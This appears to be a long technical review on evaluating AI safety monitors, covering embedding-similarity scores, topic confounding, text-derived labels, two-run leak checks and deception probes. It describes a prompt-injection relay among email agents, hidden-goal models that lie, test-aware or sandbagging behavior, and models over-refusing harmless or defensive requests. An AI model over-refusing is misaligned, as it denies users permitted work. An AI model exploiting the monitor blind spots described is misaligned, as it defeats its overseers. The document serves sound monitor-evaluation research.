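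The rotation loses no information. The second coordinate is $(z-c)/\sqrt2$, and subtracting it from the first and dividing by $\sqrt2$ recovers $c$ exactly. But nothing in unlabeled text shows which combination to take. So the proof does not show that embeddings lack information about behavior, or that a classifier trained on labeled examples would fail.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) had already proved a more general version of this result, which does not require a bell curve. For any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other and still leave the distribution of the data unchanged.

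The proof's assumption that the factors are independent is harder to accept, since credential misuse occurs mostly in transcripts about credentials. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. The proof also assumes training without supervision, whereas developers refine most sentence encoders on pairs of texts that should lie close together, which teaches the encoders a general notion of similar meaning. The proof therefore does not strictly cover these encoders, but its conclusion plausibly still applies, because nobody chose those pairs to separate theft from authorized use.

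Locatello and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting their theorem, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify the good models without labels.

For one simple kind of embedding, theory can also describe what survives. In Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, each document is a mixture of topics, a topic is a list of word probabilities, and every word is an independent draw from the mixture. If the embedding is the average of the word vectors, its expected value is

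$$\mu_d=\sum_k \theta_{dk}\,c_k$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in document $d$, and $c_k$ is the average vector of that topic's words. Two documents with the same mixture therefore have the same expected embedding. "The agent asked for permission, then copied the token" and "the agent copied the token, then asked for permission" contain the same words, so their averages are identical. Behavior can move such an embedding only by changing which words appear. Current encoders compute each token's vector in context, so word order can affect their averages, and the result does not carry over to them directly.

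### How labels and matched pairs change the result

Labels determine which combination of coordinates to use. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives, under its model of how concepts produce text, that a linear classifier can separate the internal vectors of two texts that differ in a single concept. Consistent with this, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained linear probes on two small language models with labels for simple concepts, such as scientific subject matter and positive sentiment. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on their own concept and at chance on unrelated ones.

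It is surely harder to tell from a text whether an agent had permission than to identify the text's sentiment. Labels also help only if topic and misuse vary separately in the labeled set, because otherwise topic predicts the labels as well as misuse does.

Matched pairs also provide information, and what they guarantee depends on what the two texts share. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties. For a credential monitor, *consistency* means that the misuse coordinate stays the same when the topic changes but misuse does not. *Restrictiveness* means that no other coordinate changes when only misuse changes. Neither property implies the other. Labels for misuse guarantee consistency, as do pairs that share a degree of misuse and differ in everything else. Pairs that differ only in misuse guarantee restrictiveness.

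Training on hundreds of near-identical pairs, each with one theft and one authorized password change, would teach the model to distinguish misuse from authorized use, but it would not guarantee that the misuse coordinate does not vary with topic. For that, the developer also needs examples of the same behavior in different settings.

These guarantees assume that the model reproduces the distribution of its data exactly and that every factor can be recovered from each observation. A transcript that doesn't show whether an action was permitted violates the second assumption. Shu and colleagues tested their predictions on five image datasets, not on text.

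*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that even less information can be enough to separate the factors. It treats each pair of observations as the result of an intervention that redraws some factors and keeps the rest. Training requires the number of factors that changed, but not which ones. Given unlimited data and enough variety in what the pairs share, any model that matches the data must separate the factors. The factors can still come out in any order, so a developer would need some labeled transcripts to find the coordinate for misuse. The proof also assumes that the factors are continuous and that a smooth, reversible process turns them into observations, assumptions that fit text poorly.

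### How topic can dominate cosine similarity

A similarity monitor has a different weakness. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. The monitor's problem is that cosine similarity compares whole embeddings, topic included. Li and colleagues show this by assuming a perfect encoder that stores the construct and the unwanted influences in separate coordinates, $e=[c,z]$. For two texts $i$ and $j$,

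$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2}}$$

When the $z$ vectors are much longer than the $c$ vectors, a high score mostly means "same topic".

An embedding might have three coordinates, the first for behavior and the other two for topic. The monitor's reference example is a violation at (1, 3, 0), with length √10 ≈ 3.16. A harmless text on the same topic lies at (0, 3, 0) and has a cosine similarity to the reference of 9 / (3 × 3.16) = 0.95. A violation on another topic lies at (1, 0, 3) and scores only 1 / (3.16 × 3.16) = 0.10. Any threshold low enough to catch this violation also flags the harmless text. Euclidean distance does not help either, because the harmless text is 1 unit from the reference and the violation is 4.2 units away.

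The encoder in this example already separates behavior from topic perfectly, so a better encoder would not fix the ranking. The ranking depends on the relative lengths of the two parts. If every topic part has the same length and the behavior parts are identical, the violation outranks the harmless text only when the topic part is less than about 0.79 times as long as the behavior part. In the example, the topic part is three times as long.

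Real embeddings can also give a lot of weight to an unwanted attribute. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, studied searches in which a document should retrieve its counterpart in another language based on content, so language was the unwanted attribute. They used labels to find the directions that predict language and removed them, changing the embeddings as little as possible. In one multilingual search task, this raised the share of searches that ranked the right document first from 18% to 83%.

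A developer could remove topic in the same way, but Fan and colleagues point out that removing an attribute can also distort the content if the two are related. Credential misuse is closely related to the topic of credentials, so erasing the topic could erase part of the misuse signal. Unwanted attributes that nobody labeled would remain.

Another option is counterfactual neutralization, the rule in Li and colleagues' protocol that subtracts the score of a neutral rewrite. A language model removes the behavior from the text and keeps everything else, and the score becomes

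$$\hat C=f(e_{\text{obs}})-f(e_{\text{base}})$$

Here $f$ is the similarity to the reference, $e_{\text{obs}}$ is the embedding of the original text, and $e_{\text{base}}$ is the embedding of the rewrite. In the example, a perfect rewrite sets the first coordinate to 0.

| Text | Embedding | Original score | Score of rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, same topic | (0, 3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
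| Violation, other topic | (1, 0, 3) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Violation, same topic | (1, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both violations now outrank the harmless text, but the same behavior scores 0.10 on one topic and 0.05 on the other. With a threshold of 0.08, the monitor would miss an exact copy of its own reference example. Because the cosine formula divides by length, its result cannot exceed 1, and a same-topic text already scores 0.95 without the behavior. A plain dot product would give both violations a difference of 1, but many encoders rescale their output to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine.

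Neutralization also depends on the rewrite. If the language model shifts the topic of the harmless text slightly, from (0, 3, 0) to (0, 3, 1), the rewrite scores 0.90 and the harmless text receives a difference of 0.05, about as much as the same-topic violation. The rewriting model must also recognize the behavior to remove it, which is most of the monitor's job. Calling a language model for every transcript would also give up the low cost that made embeddings attractive. Li and colleagues list experiments with such designs as future work.

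### Labels that depend on wording

Evaluators often test a monitor against labels derived from the text, such as whether it contains a certain phrase. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examined DonkeyRail, a public classifier that measures word overlap to detect instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. DonkeyRail had an AUROC of 0.998 on 2,995 stored test texts, but the labels matched exactly whether a text contained a fixed roleplay phrase and did not record whether any later agent followed the instruction.

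Xiao proved that a score with a perfect AUROC against a text-based label can have any AUROC against actual behavior. In the proof, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the text label is "unsafe" whenever the score is above 0.5, so the AUROC against this label is 1. The behavior matches the text label in a random share $a$ of transcripts and is the opposite in the rest, where $a$ can be any number between 0 and 1. The AUROC against behavior is then $a$.

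To find the AUROC against behavior, draw one transcript with unsafe behavior and one with safe behavior. The unsafe one has a score in the upper half with probability $a$, and the safe one has a score in the lower half with probability $a$. Both happen with probability $a^2$, and then the order is certainly right. With probability $2a(1-a)$ both scores fall in the same half, and the order is right half the time. In the remaining cases it is wrong. The total is

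$$a^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2a(1-a)=a$$

At $a=0.3$, the monitor ranks transcripts by behavior worse than a coin toss would, while its AUROC against the text label is still 1.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that real monitors do this badly. Wording and behavior are usually related, and Xiao gives a condition under which the result does transfer. For any set of scores, the share of truly unsafe transcripts that fall in it must be within 5 percentage points of the share of text-labeled unsafe transcripts that do. If the same holds for safe transcripts, the AUROC measured against text labels differs from the AUROC measured against true behavior by at most 0.10.

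Checking the condition requires both kinds of label on the same transcripts. The DonkeyRail records had only text-based labels, so Xiao ran a separate experiment that recorded what later agents did. A developer with limited time for review can add labels from server records or observed outcomes to a random sample of transcripts that already have text-based labels.

### Permissions missing from the transcript

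Some verdicts depend on facts that a transcript may not contain. Under the earlier definition of credential misuse, an agent needs permission from someone entitled to give it. Suppose users at two companies each ask an agent to log in with the administrator's token, and the agent does so. One user runs the database, and the other is a contractor without access rights. If the transcripts are identical, any monitor that computes its score from the transcript alone gives both the same score, so any threshold misclassifies one of them.

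Randomizing the verdict would not help. Xiao considers a classifier that answers "authorized" with probability $p$. Its expected accuracy on the pair is $\frac12p+\frac12(1-p)=\frac12$ for any $p$. Xiao also built 64 pairs of byte-identical transcripts that fell under opposite policies. A constant answer based on the text was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a check that consulted the policy was right in all 128. The design guarantees both numbers, so they do not measure how any real monitor performs. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves more generally that no evaluator, human or otherwise, can give different verdicts on two inputs it cannot tell apart.

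A developer can remove this limit by adding the missing fact (the user's access rights) to the transcript, or by narrowing the construct to "uses a credential without any permission visible in the transcript". The problem affects similarity monitors more often than the proof alone would imply, because splitting a transcript can separate an action from the message that permitted it. Two pieces can then be identical even when the full transcripts differ.

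### Behavior that only two runs reveal

Other kinds of unsafe behavior are defined by a difference between two runs. Suppose an assistant that serves many customers tells one of them, "Your delivery address is 12 Mill Lane." Nothing in the sentence shows whether the address belongs to this customer or to another. The reply is a leak if it changes when someone else's stored data changes, and checking that requires a second run. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) puts models that act differently when they detect a test and models that deliberately underperform in the same class.

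Xu measures how much a single transcript can reveal with a standard bound from statistics. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of transcripts from safe runs and $P_1$ the distribution from runs with a violation. Balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of recall and the share of safe transcripts that the monitor does not flag. For every monitor that receives one transcript at a time,

$$\text{BA}\le \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\text{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

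The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap.

For example, suppose a service produces only three transcripts, A, B and C. Safe runs produce them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and violating runs produce them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The largest difference in probability for any set of transcripts is 0.3, for the set containing only C. The bound is therefore 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65, or 65%. A monitor that flags only C reaches this bound, because it catches 50% of violating runs and leaves 80% of safe runs unflagged.

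Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of transcripts from safe runs and from runs with a violation. If a monitor approves the set of transcripts $A$, its balanced accuracy is $\frac12+\frac12[P_0(A)-P_1(A)]$. The total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$ is the largest value of $P_0(A)-P_1(A)$ over all sets $A$, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed one half plus half that distance. The best possible monitor reaches this limit by flagging the transcripts that are more likely under $P_1$ than under $P_0$.

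Xu built a test with a known distance to see how close monitors come to the bound. A user asks for one of 40 kinds of personal data, and the assistant states a value. Each kind has four interchangeable values. A fair coin decides which of two values belongs to the user, so leaked and correct values have the same distribution and the distance is 0. Xu then raised the distance by making some leaked values the wrong kind, such as a blood type when the user asked for an address, until every leak was the wrong kind and the distance was 1.

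Nine language models served as monitors, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all older than the current generation. At a distance of 0, all nine scored at chance, the best possible score at that distance. At a distance of 1, a 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the value was on the list for that kind of data. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

Most of that shortfall came from the instructions. Xu added a rule to check whether the value was the right kind for the request. For the seven models tested with and without it, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to the bound. At a distance of 0, the rule did not help (50.3% without it and 49.2% with it), as the theorem requires.

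Xu then returned to leaks that one transcript cannot reveal and varied the monitor's input. The second run used different data for the other customer. Under the rule, the monitor had to block the reply if the stated value differed from the comparison value.

| Information available to the monitor | Average without the rule | Average with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
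| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the user's stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help, because the models mostly repeated the value they had already received. Their imagined value matched the true one in 1.2% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random guessing among four values. The models were allowed to answer that they could not verify the reply, but did so in only 12.6% of the undecidable cases.

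The remedy was less reliable for a second behavior, sycophancy, in which a model's verdict follows the opinion of the person asking. Monitors given one transcript again performed at chance. Given the rule and two runs with opposite opinions, they averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50%. Xu did not study underperformance or the detection of tests, so the results apply to them by analogy.

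Running everything twice and comparing the results is also harder outside a controlled test, because a model may word the same answer differently each time. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared whole replies caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. A model that recognizes the second run as a test can also behave well in both runs.

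Xu's test also needed validation. Xu wrote the pairs of values in the first version by hand, and two leading language models classified all 40 cases as impossible to decide from one transcript. A simple count then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have beaten chance by flagging larger or later values, without any evidence of a leak. Correcting the pairs overturned three of Xu's findings.

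### What remains for experiments

None of these proofs gives numbers for a real monitor. The cosine example depends on how long the behavior part of an embedding is compared with the topic part, and no theorem gives that ratio for a particular encoder and set of transcripts. An evaluator can estimate the ratio's effect with two kinds of pairs. Adding the behavior to a harmless text while keeping its subject the same shows how much behavior changes the score. Moving a violation to another subject shows how much topic changes it. If the second change is much larger than the first, the monitor will rank texts as in the example.

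Evaluators can compute a version of Xu's bound for a single similarity score. They subtract the false-positive rate from recall at each threshold and take the largest difference. The best balanced accuracy the score can reach with any threshold is half of that difference plus one half. For example, if the largest difference is 0.4, balanced accuracy cannot exceed 70%. A different monitor might still do much better on the same transcripts, since the embedding may have lost information that the text contains. Evaluators can get some idea of how much was lost by comparing the score with a judge that reads the whole transcript.

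Theory also gives little guidance on whether removing unwanted information from embeddings will work. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tried to remove language and source from embeddings of six document collections without using labels. One of their methods clusters the embeddings and removes whatever distinguishes the clusters. On summaries of Swiss court decisions in three languages, it matched the version that used true language labels, and 96.9% of searches found the right document among the first ten results. It removed less of the unwanted information on summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources. A linear classifier could recover the source with an AUROC of 0.70 after this method, compared with 0.62 after removal with true labels.

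The difference depended largely on whether the clusters happened to match the unwanted attribute. Kiepura and colleagues could check this only afterwards, using the labels. In agent transcripts, the clusters might follow topic, or they might follow the behavior the monitor is supposed to detect, in which case the method would remove the information the monitor needs.

Kiepura and colleagues also found that search could improve while much of the unwanted information remained, and that removing more of it did not always help. In some cases, a small neural network could still recover the attribute after removal even though a linear classifier barely could. A developer who removes topic information from a monitor's embeddings therefore has to measure separately how much of it remains and whether the monitor catches more violations at the same false-positive rate.

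## Experiments with harmless text that resembles unsafe behavior

An evaluator can test whether a monitor depends on topic without examining its embeddings. The evaluator runs the monitor on harmless texts that resemble unsafe ones only in topic or form, and counts the flags. This is the most direct test of discriminant validity, because the texts contain features that usually accompany the unsafe behavior but not the behavior itself.

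Besides counting how many topical neighbors (harmless texts that resemble unsafe ones) the monitor flags, the evaluator needs to measure how often it flags unsafe texts of the same kind and ordinary harmless texts at the same threshold. Without the rate on unsafe texts, a monitor that never flags anything would get a perfect result. If the rate on topical neighbors is close to the rate on ordinary texts, the features that neighbors share with unsafe texts have little effect on the monitor. If it is close to the rate on unsafe texts, the monitor is responding to little besides those features.

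*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports an extreme case, although it concerns a model's own refusals and not a monitor. The researchers generated a harmless twin for each of 150 harmful requests. Each twin kept the sensitive words but asked for something like a lesson or a security audit. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters refused 148 of the harmful requests but also 142 of the twins. Its balanced accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

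### Authorized copying in an email relay

DonkeyRail is the classifier that scored almost perfectly against text-based labels. Xiao tested it against actual behavior in a relay of three email agents. The first agent receives ten old emails and a new message that asks it to confirm a meeting. One of the old emails is an attack that tells the agent to do a small, harmless calculation the user never requested, and to pass the instruction on in its reply. The second agent receives that reply among its own old emails, and the third agent receives the second agent's reply.

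Every agent gets a new number to calculate with, so copying an earlier answer does not work. Xiao calls the first agent's output functional if both later agents carry out the calculation correctly. The output's wording and the monitor's score do not affect this label.

DonkeyRail measures word overlap instead of using embeddings. It compares a reply with each old email in three ways: shared short phrases, the longest run of words in the same order, and matching words (including word forms and synonyms). A logistic regression turns the highest value of each measure into a probability.

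For the harmless comparison, Xiao collected 192 test replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, across four ordinary tasks. In the quotation and template tasks, the user explicitly asked the model to copy text, and none of the source emails contained an attack.

| Harmless task | Luna replies flagged | Sol replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a message | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
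| Quote an email word for word | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Paraphrase an email | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Reuse an email as a template | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| All tasks | 70 of 192 | 98 of 192 |

The monitor also missed real cases. Of 72 attack variants, 19 produced functional outputs from Luna, and DonkeyRail missed 8 of those at its default threshold. Sol never passed the instruction on, so the monitor's recall for Sol is undefined. Because the samples are small, Xiao's 95% intervals for Luna are wide, from 35% to 77% for recall and from 22% to 52% for the false-positive rate.

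Luna set off fewer false alarms than Sol because it did the tasks less well, not because the monitor was more accurate. Luna copied the full source text in only 30 of its 96 quotation and template tasks, while Sol did so in 93. DonkeyRail flagged every one of these copies. If every flag had blocked a reply, the number of tasks Sol completed across all four types would have fallen from 188 to 93.

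To reduce false alarms, Xiao raised the threshold. He chose it on a separate set of 192 harmless replies per model, allowing at most three false alarms, and none occurred there. The test replies used new request templates and email formats, and the monitor flagged 15 of Luna's and 69 of Sol's. It caught only 1 of the 19 functional outputs at this threshold. Since templates and formats changed together, the experiment can't show which change made the calibration fail. An earlier run used the same templates for calibration and testing. The stricter threshold raised no false alarms in that run, but it also caught none of 13 functional outputs.

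When Xiao compared functional outputs with harmless replies, the AUROC was 0.64 in the main run and 0.41 in the earlier one, so the scores overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them.

Part of this result must also hold for embeddings, because an encoder gives identical texts identical vectors. A similarity monitor that compared replies with old emails would score a word-for-word copy at 1, whether or not the user had asked for it. It might miss fewer cases, because paraphrases have similar embeddings, but Xiao did not test an encoder.

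*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) gives another reason to expect the problem with embeddings. It studied language models that refuse legitimate requests from people defending computer systems. A classifier given only a prompt's embedding predicted these refusals with an AUROC of 0.827, while keywords gave 0.572, not far above chance. Refused prompts also clustered together, with refusals making up 32.7% of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with 12.3% of prompts overall. These refusals came from models, not monitors, but a similarity monitor would face the same difficulty because a defender who asks how an attack works has to write something close to what an attacker would write.

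### Alarming words in harmless questions

A test with single sentences takes less work. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. But they also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, such as "How to kill a Python process".

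In another of their tests, a language model rewrote the harmful prompts with harmless content but the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites. When the language model paraphrased the rewrites into different sentence patterns, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of the harmful datasets.

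Another possible explanation for the paraphrase result is that these probes classify most unfamiliar text as harmless. After training on one harmful collection, they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two others. Testing them on the original harmful prompts, paraphrased in the same way, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the probes missed those too, their low flag rate on the harmless paraphrases would be little evidence about the effect of phrasing. The high rates on XSTest and on the grammatical rewrites hold under either explanation.

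Wang and colleagues also tested a simple baseline classifier that counted words and short phrases. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections, and usually more than 95%. The collections therefore differ enough in wording that near-perfect accuracy on them is weak evidence for any monitor. Language models also classified prompts almost perfectly when asked directly, but Wang and colleagues tested this on the original collections and not on XSTest or the rewrites, so it doesn't show that an LLM judge would be more accurate on matched text.

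Current guard models do much better on a related test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several of them on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection (hiding instructions for a model in text that it will process). Granite's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. For Qwen3Guard it rose from 0% to 3.5%, and for WildGuard from 0.9% to 2.7%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model raised no false alarms. The counts are tiny (3.5% is four prompts), but a rate that rises with each added word suggests that the words cause the false alarms. The test may also be easy for guard models, which mostly screen for harmful content and are less likely to react to injection vocabulary.

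Alarming words can cause more wrongful refusals when the topic is security. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection, rather than monitors, on 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". Some samples were general text and others were about security. Models trained with a method called StruQ wrongly refused about 70% of both types, including a line of documentation about how to "ignore whitespace differences". Models trained with another method, SecAlign, refused 3.3% to 6.7% of the general samples but 45% to 65% of the security samples. An evaluator who tested only the general samples would have missed SecAlign's high refusal rate on security text.

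### Fiction, role-play and lie detectors

Harmless texts that resemble deception include fiction, role-play and honest answers that someone would have preferred the model not to give. Researchers build many deception probes by giving a language model the same factual statements, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, and training a classifier to distinguish the resulting internal vectors.

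Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the standard version of this probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged an honest answer from a model that had been prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and encouraged to play down bad news. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the model told the truth. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On a set of lies about well-known facts told under similar pressure, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

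They then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, some of them aimed at a particular type of deception such as concealment or bluffing. Across ten test sets, the standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each set raised the mean to 0.797, but this overstates the benefit because the probes were chosen and scored on the same examples. A fairer test used synthetic examples of 16 types of deception, with a probe assigned to each type in advance. The assigned probe beat the standard probe for 12 types and ranked among the top three probes for 8, so targeting seems to help, but not reliably.

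*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted responses that stated nothing relevant, true or false, after honest and deceptive instructions. Deception probes still separated the two conditions, even though no response contained a lie. A high AUROC on this task therefore shows that a probe detects the instruction, but not whether it detects lies.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough matched test of such probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models to questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. Each model answered every question once truthfully, as a helpful assistant, and once in the role of someone who would deny the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. Most existing probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well. But all of the false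 answers and none of the true ones followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt.

To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same role-play prompt. They also ran a test in which the true answer disobeyed the prompt and the false one obeyed it. For example, the prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the model's reply to 7 + 6 was either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives each probe's AUROC for rating true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

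| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

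Two of these probes fell below chance once the prompts matched. The next two still did well with matched prompts but failed the bracket test almost completely, which suggests they had learned to treat obedient answers as true. The new probe's training data included questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, so that truth and obedience conflicted. Its perfect score on the bracket test is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence. A probe can pass several such tests and still fail another. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 with matched role-play prompts.

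The two studies of role-play also differ on which texts count as harmless. Von Klinski and colleagues count a conspiracy theorist's false claim as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and could still mislead a user. Natarajan and colleagues treat flags on harmless role-play as errors. A probe that flags every falsehood spoken in character would do well in the first study and badly in the second. Before choosing the harmless texts, the evaluator has to define whether such falsehoods are part of what the monitor should detect, or the false-positive rate will have no clear meaning.

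*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer result that is much more favorable to probes. It tested a probe on two specially trained models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though one of them has it. With the models' reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts reveals the lie. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on data like its training set, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the true denials.

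A related test makes it less likely that the probe had merely picked up some other difference between the two models. In that test, probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with AUROCs of up to 0.997. The training data probably helped. Most of the 163,016 training transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", after an answer that was either true or false. Both "Yes" and "No" are therefore lies in some transcripts and true in others, so the probe could not learn the label from the reply alone.

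### How to build matched examples

Writing a closely matched harmless text by hand for each unsafe one is slow, and careless matches contain differences that reveal the label. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins et al., 2026) describes a procedure for producing matched texts in bulk. The paper applies it to ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, but the same steps would suit a safety monitor.

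The researchers first defined the concept, then revised the definition after several people had labeled draft examples and compared their reasons. They used 30,000 short passages from old books as sentence templates. For each template, a language model wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both following the template's structure. When the concept was envy, the instructions banned "envy", "jealous" and related words. The settings ranged from offices to sports so that the concept wasn't tied to any one subject.

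A language model can fail to write what it is asked for, so the team checked the labels. They refined a separate classification prompt until its labels matched human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. They then used it to classify every text according to the definition and kept only pairs whose two halves received opposite labels. Four people also independently labeled several hundred texts about ambition and envy. They disagreed about some of them, with an agreement score of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

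These precautions did not remove the clues in the wording. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the vectors that a language model assigns to words before it processes them in context. A probe trained on these averages, which contain no word order, still detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Probes on the vector for the last token, deeper in the same model, reached about 92%. For example, in one pair, the ambitious text reads "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and its twin reads "I need the followers to see this". The structure is similar, but "aim" and "reach" occur only in the first.

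This word-only check takes little effort, and anyone who builds matched pairs should report its result. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes 155,769 harmless twins, made mainly to train a guard model, that keep the topic and sensitive vocabulary the same and change only the intent. According to the paper, intent is then the only thing the model can learn from. That claim may be too strong, because each twin uses one of nine legitimate angles, and an angle such as journalism or self-defense plausibly has its own vocabulary, which would appear mostly in the harmless texts.

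For credential misuse, an evaluator could copy real transcripts of authorized password changes and make each copy unsafe by altering as little as possible, for example only the user's permission or the address that receives a file. A word-only classifier will still do somewhat better than chance at telling the copies from the originals, because a theft has to appear somewhere in the text. It matters whether the classifier relies on the altered command or on incidental phrases, and the evaluator can usually find out by reading its most heavily weighted words.

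The labels on the harmless half of the set also need checking, because a wrong label makes a correct flag count as a false alarm. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviewed a small sample of a detector's apparent false alarms. One "benign" text was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so the detector had been right to flag it. Wrong labels did not explain most of the false alarms, and changing the threshold would not have helped. Half of the scores in the group that the audit examined lay between 0.45 and 0.52, and a threshold high enough to clear them would have missed a comparable number of real attacks.

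### Why these rates do not describe real traffic

The overall false-positive rate depends partly on how many topical neighbors the evaluator includes in the test. Half of Xiao's harmless replies involved copying, and Xiao points out that the rates are not estimates for real email. For Luna, the monitor flagged 68 of 96 copying replies (71%) and 2 of the 96 others (2%), or 36% overall. If copying made up 5% of harmless replies instead of half, the overall rate would be 0.05 × 71% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 5.5%. At 1%, it would be just under 3%. Far fewer users would notice false positives, but the monitor would be no better at distinguishing authorized copying from an attack.

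The same goes for XSTest, which consists of questions written to sound alarming. A flag rate of 40% to 80% on such questions might be a minor nuisance in a cooking app but a serious fault in a service for system administrators. Invented examples can also omit the harmless texts that cause most false alarms in practice, which developers tend to discover only by reading what a deployed monitor flags. To predict the number of false alarms, a developer has to draw a random sample of its own traffic, count how often each kind of harmless lookalike occurs, and weight the flag rates from the experiments by those frequencies.

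## Experiments that keep the behavior and change the text

Harmless texts that resemble unsafe ones reveal a monitor's false alarms, but a monitor that responds to wording will also miss unsafe texts that lack the usual wording. An evaluator can measure these misses by keeping the behavior or intent fixed and changing the text. For example, an agent that copies an access token without permission may discuss its plan at length, mention it in passing, or run the command without writing anything about it. All three transcripts contain the same misuse, so a valid score should barely change between them.

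The evaluator sets the threshold beforehand on separate harmless texts, then counts how many verdicts change between versions of a text. Someone also has to check that the versions share the behavior, because a rewrite that makes a request milder should lower the score. A monitor that gives every text the same score would never change its verdict, so the evaluator also needs to measure recall and the false-positive rate.

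### Harmful requests at three levels of explicitness

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, applied this design to 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request has three versions: indirect (the aim is implied), direct (the aim is stated plainly) and blunt (nothing is softened). The original is one version, and a language model wrote the other two. That model and a second one had to agree that each rewrite asked for the same thing in the same detail. For 242 requests, this took more than one attempt.

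Two people then checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the request had stayed the same in 97% of them, and the other in all of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. These ratings therefore support the contrast between indirect wording and the other two more strongly than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

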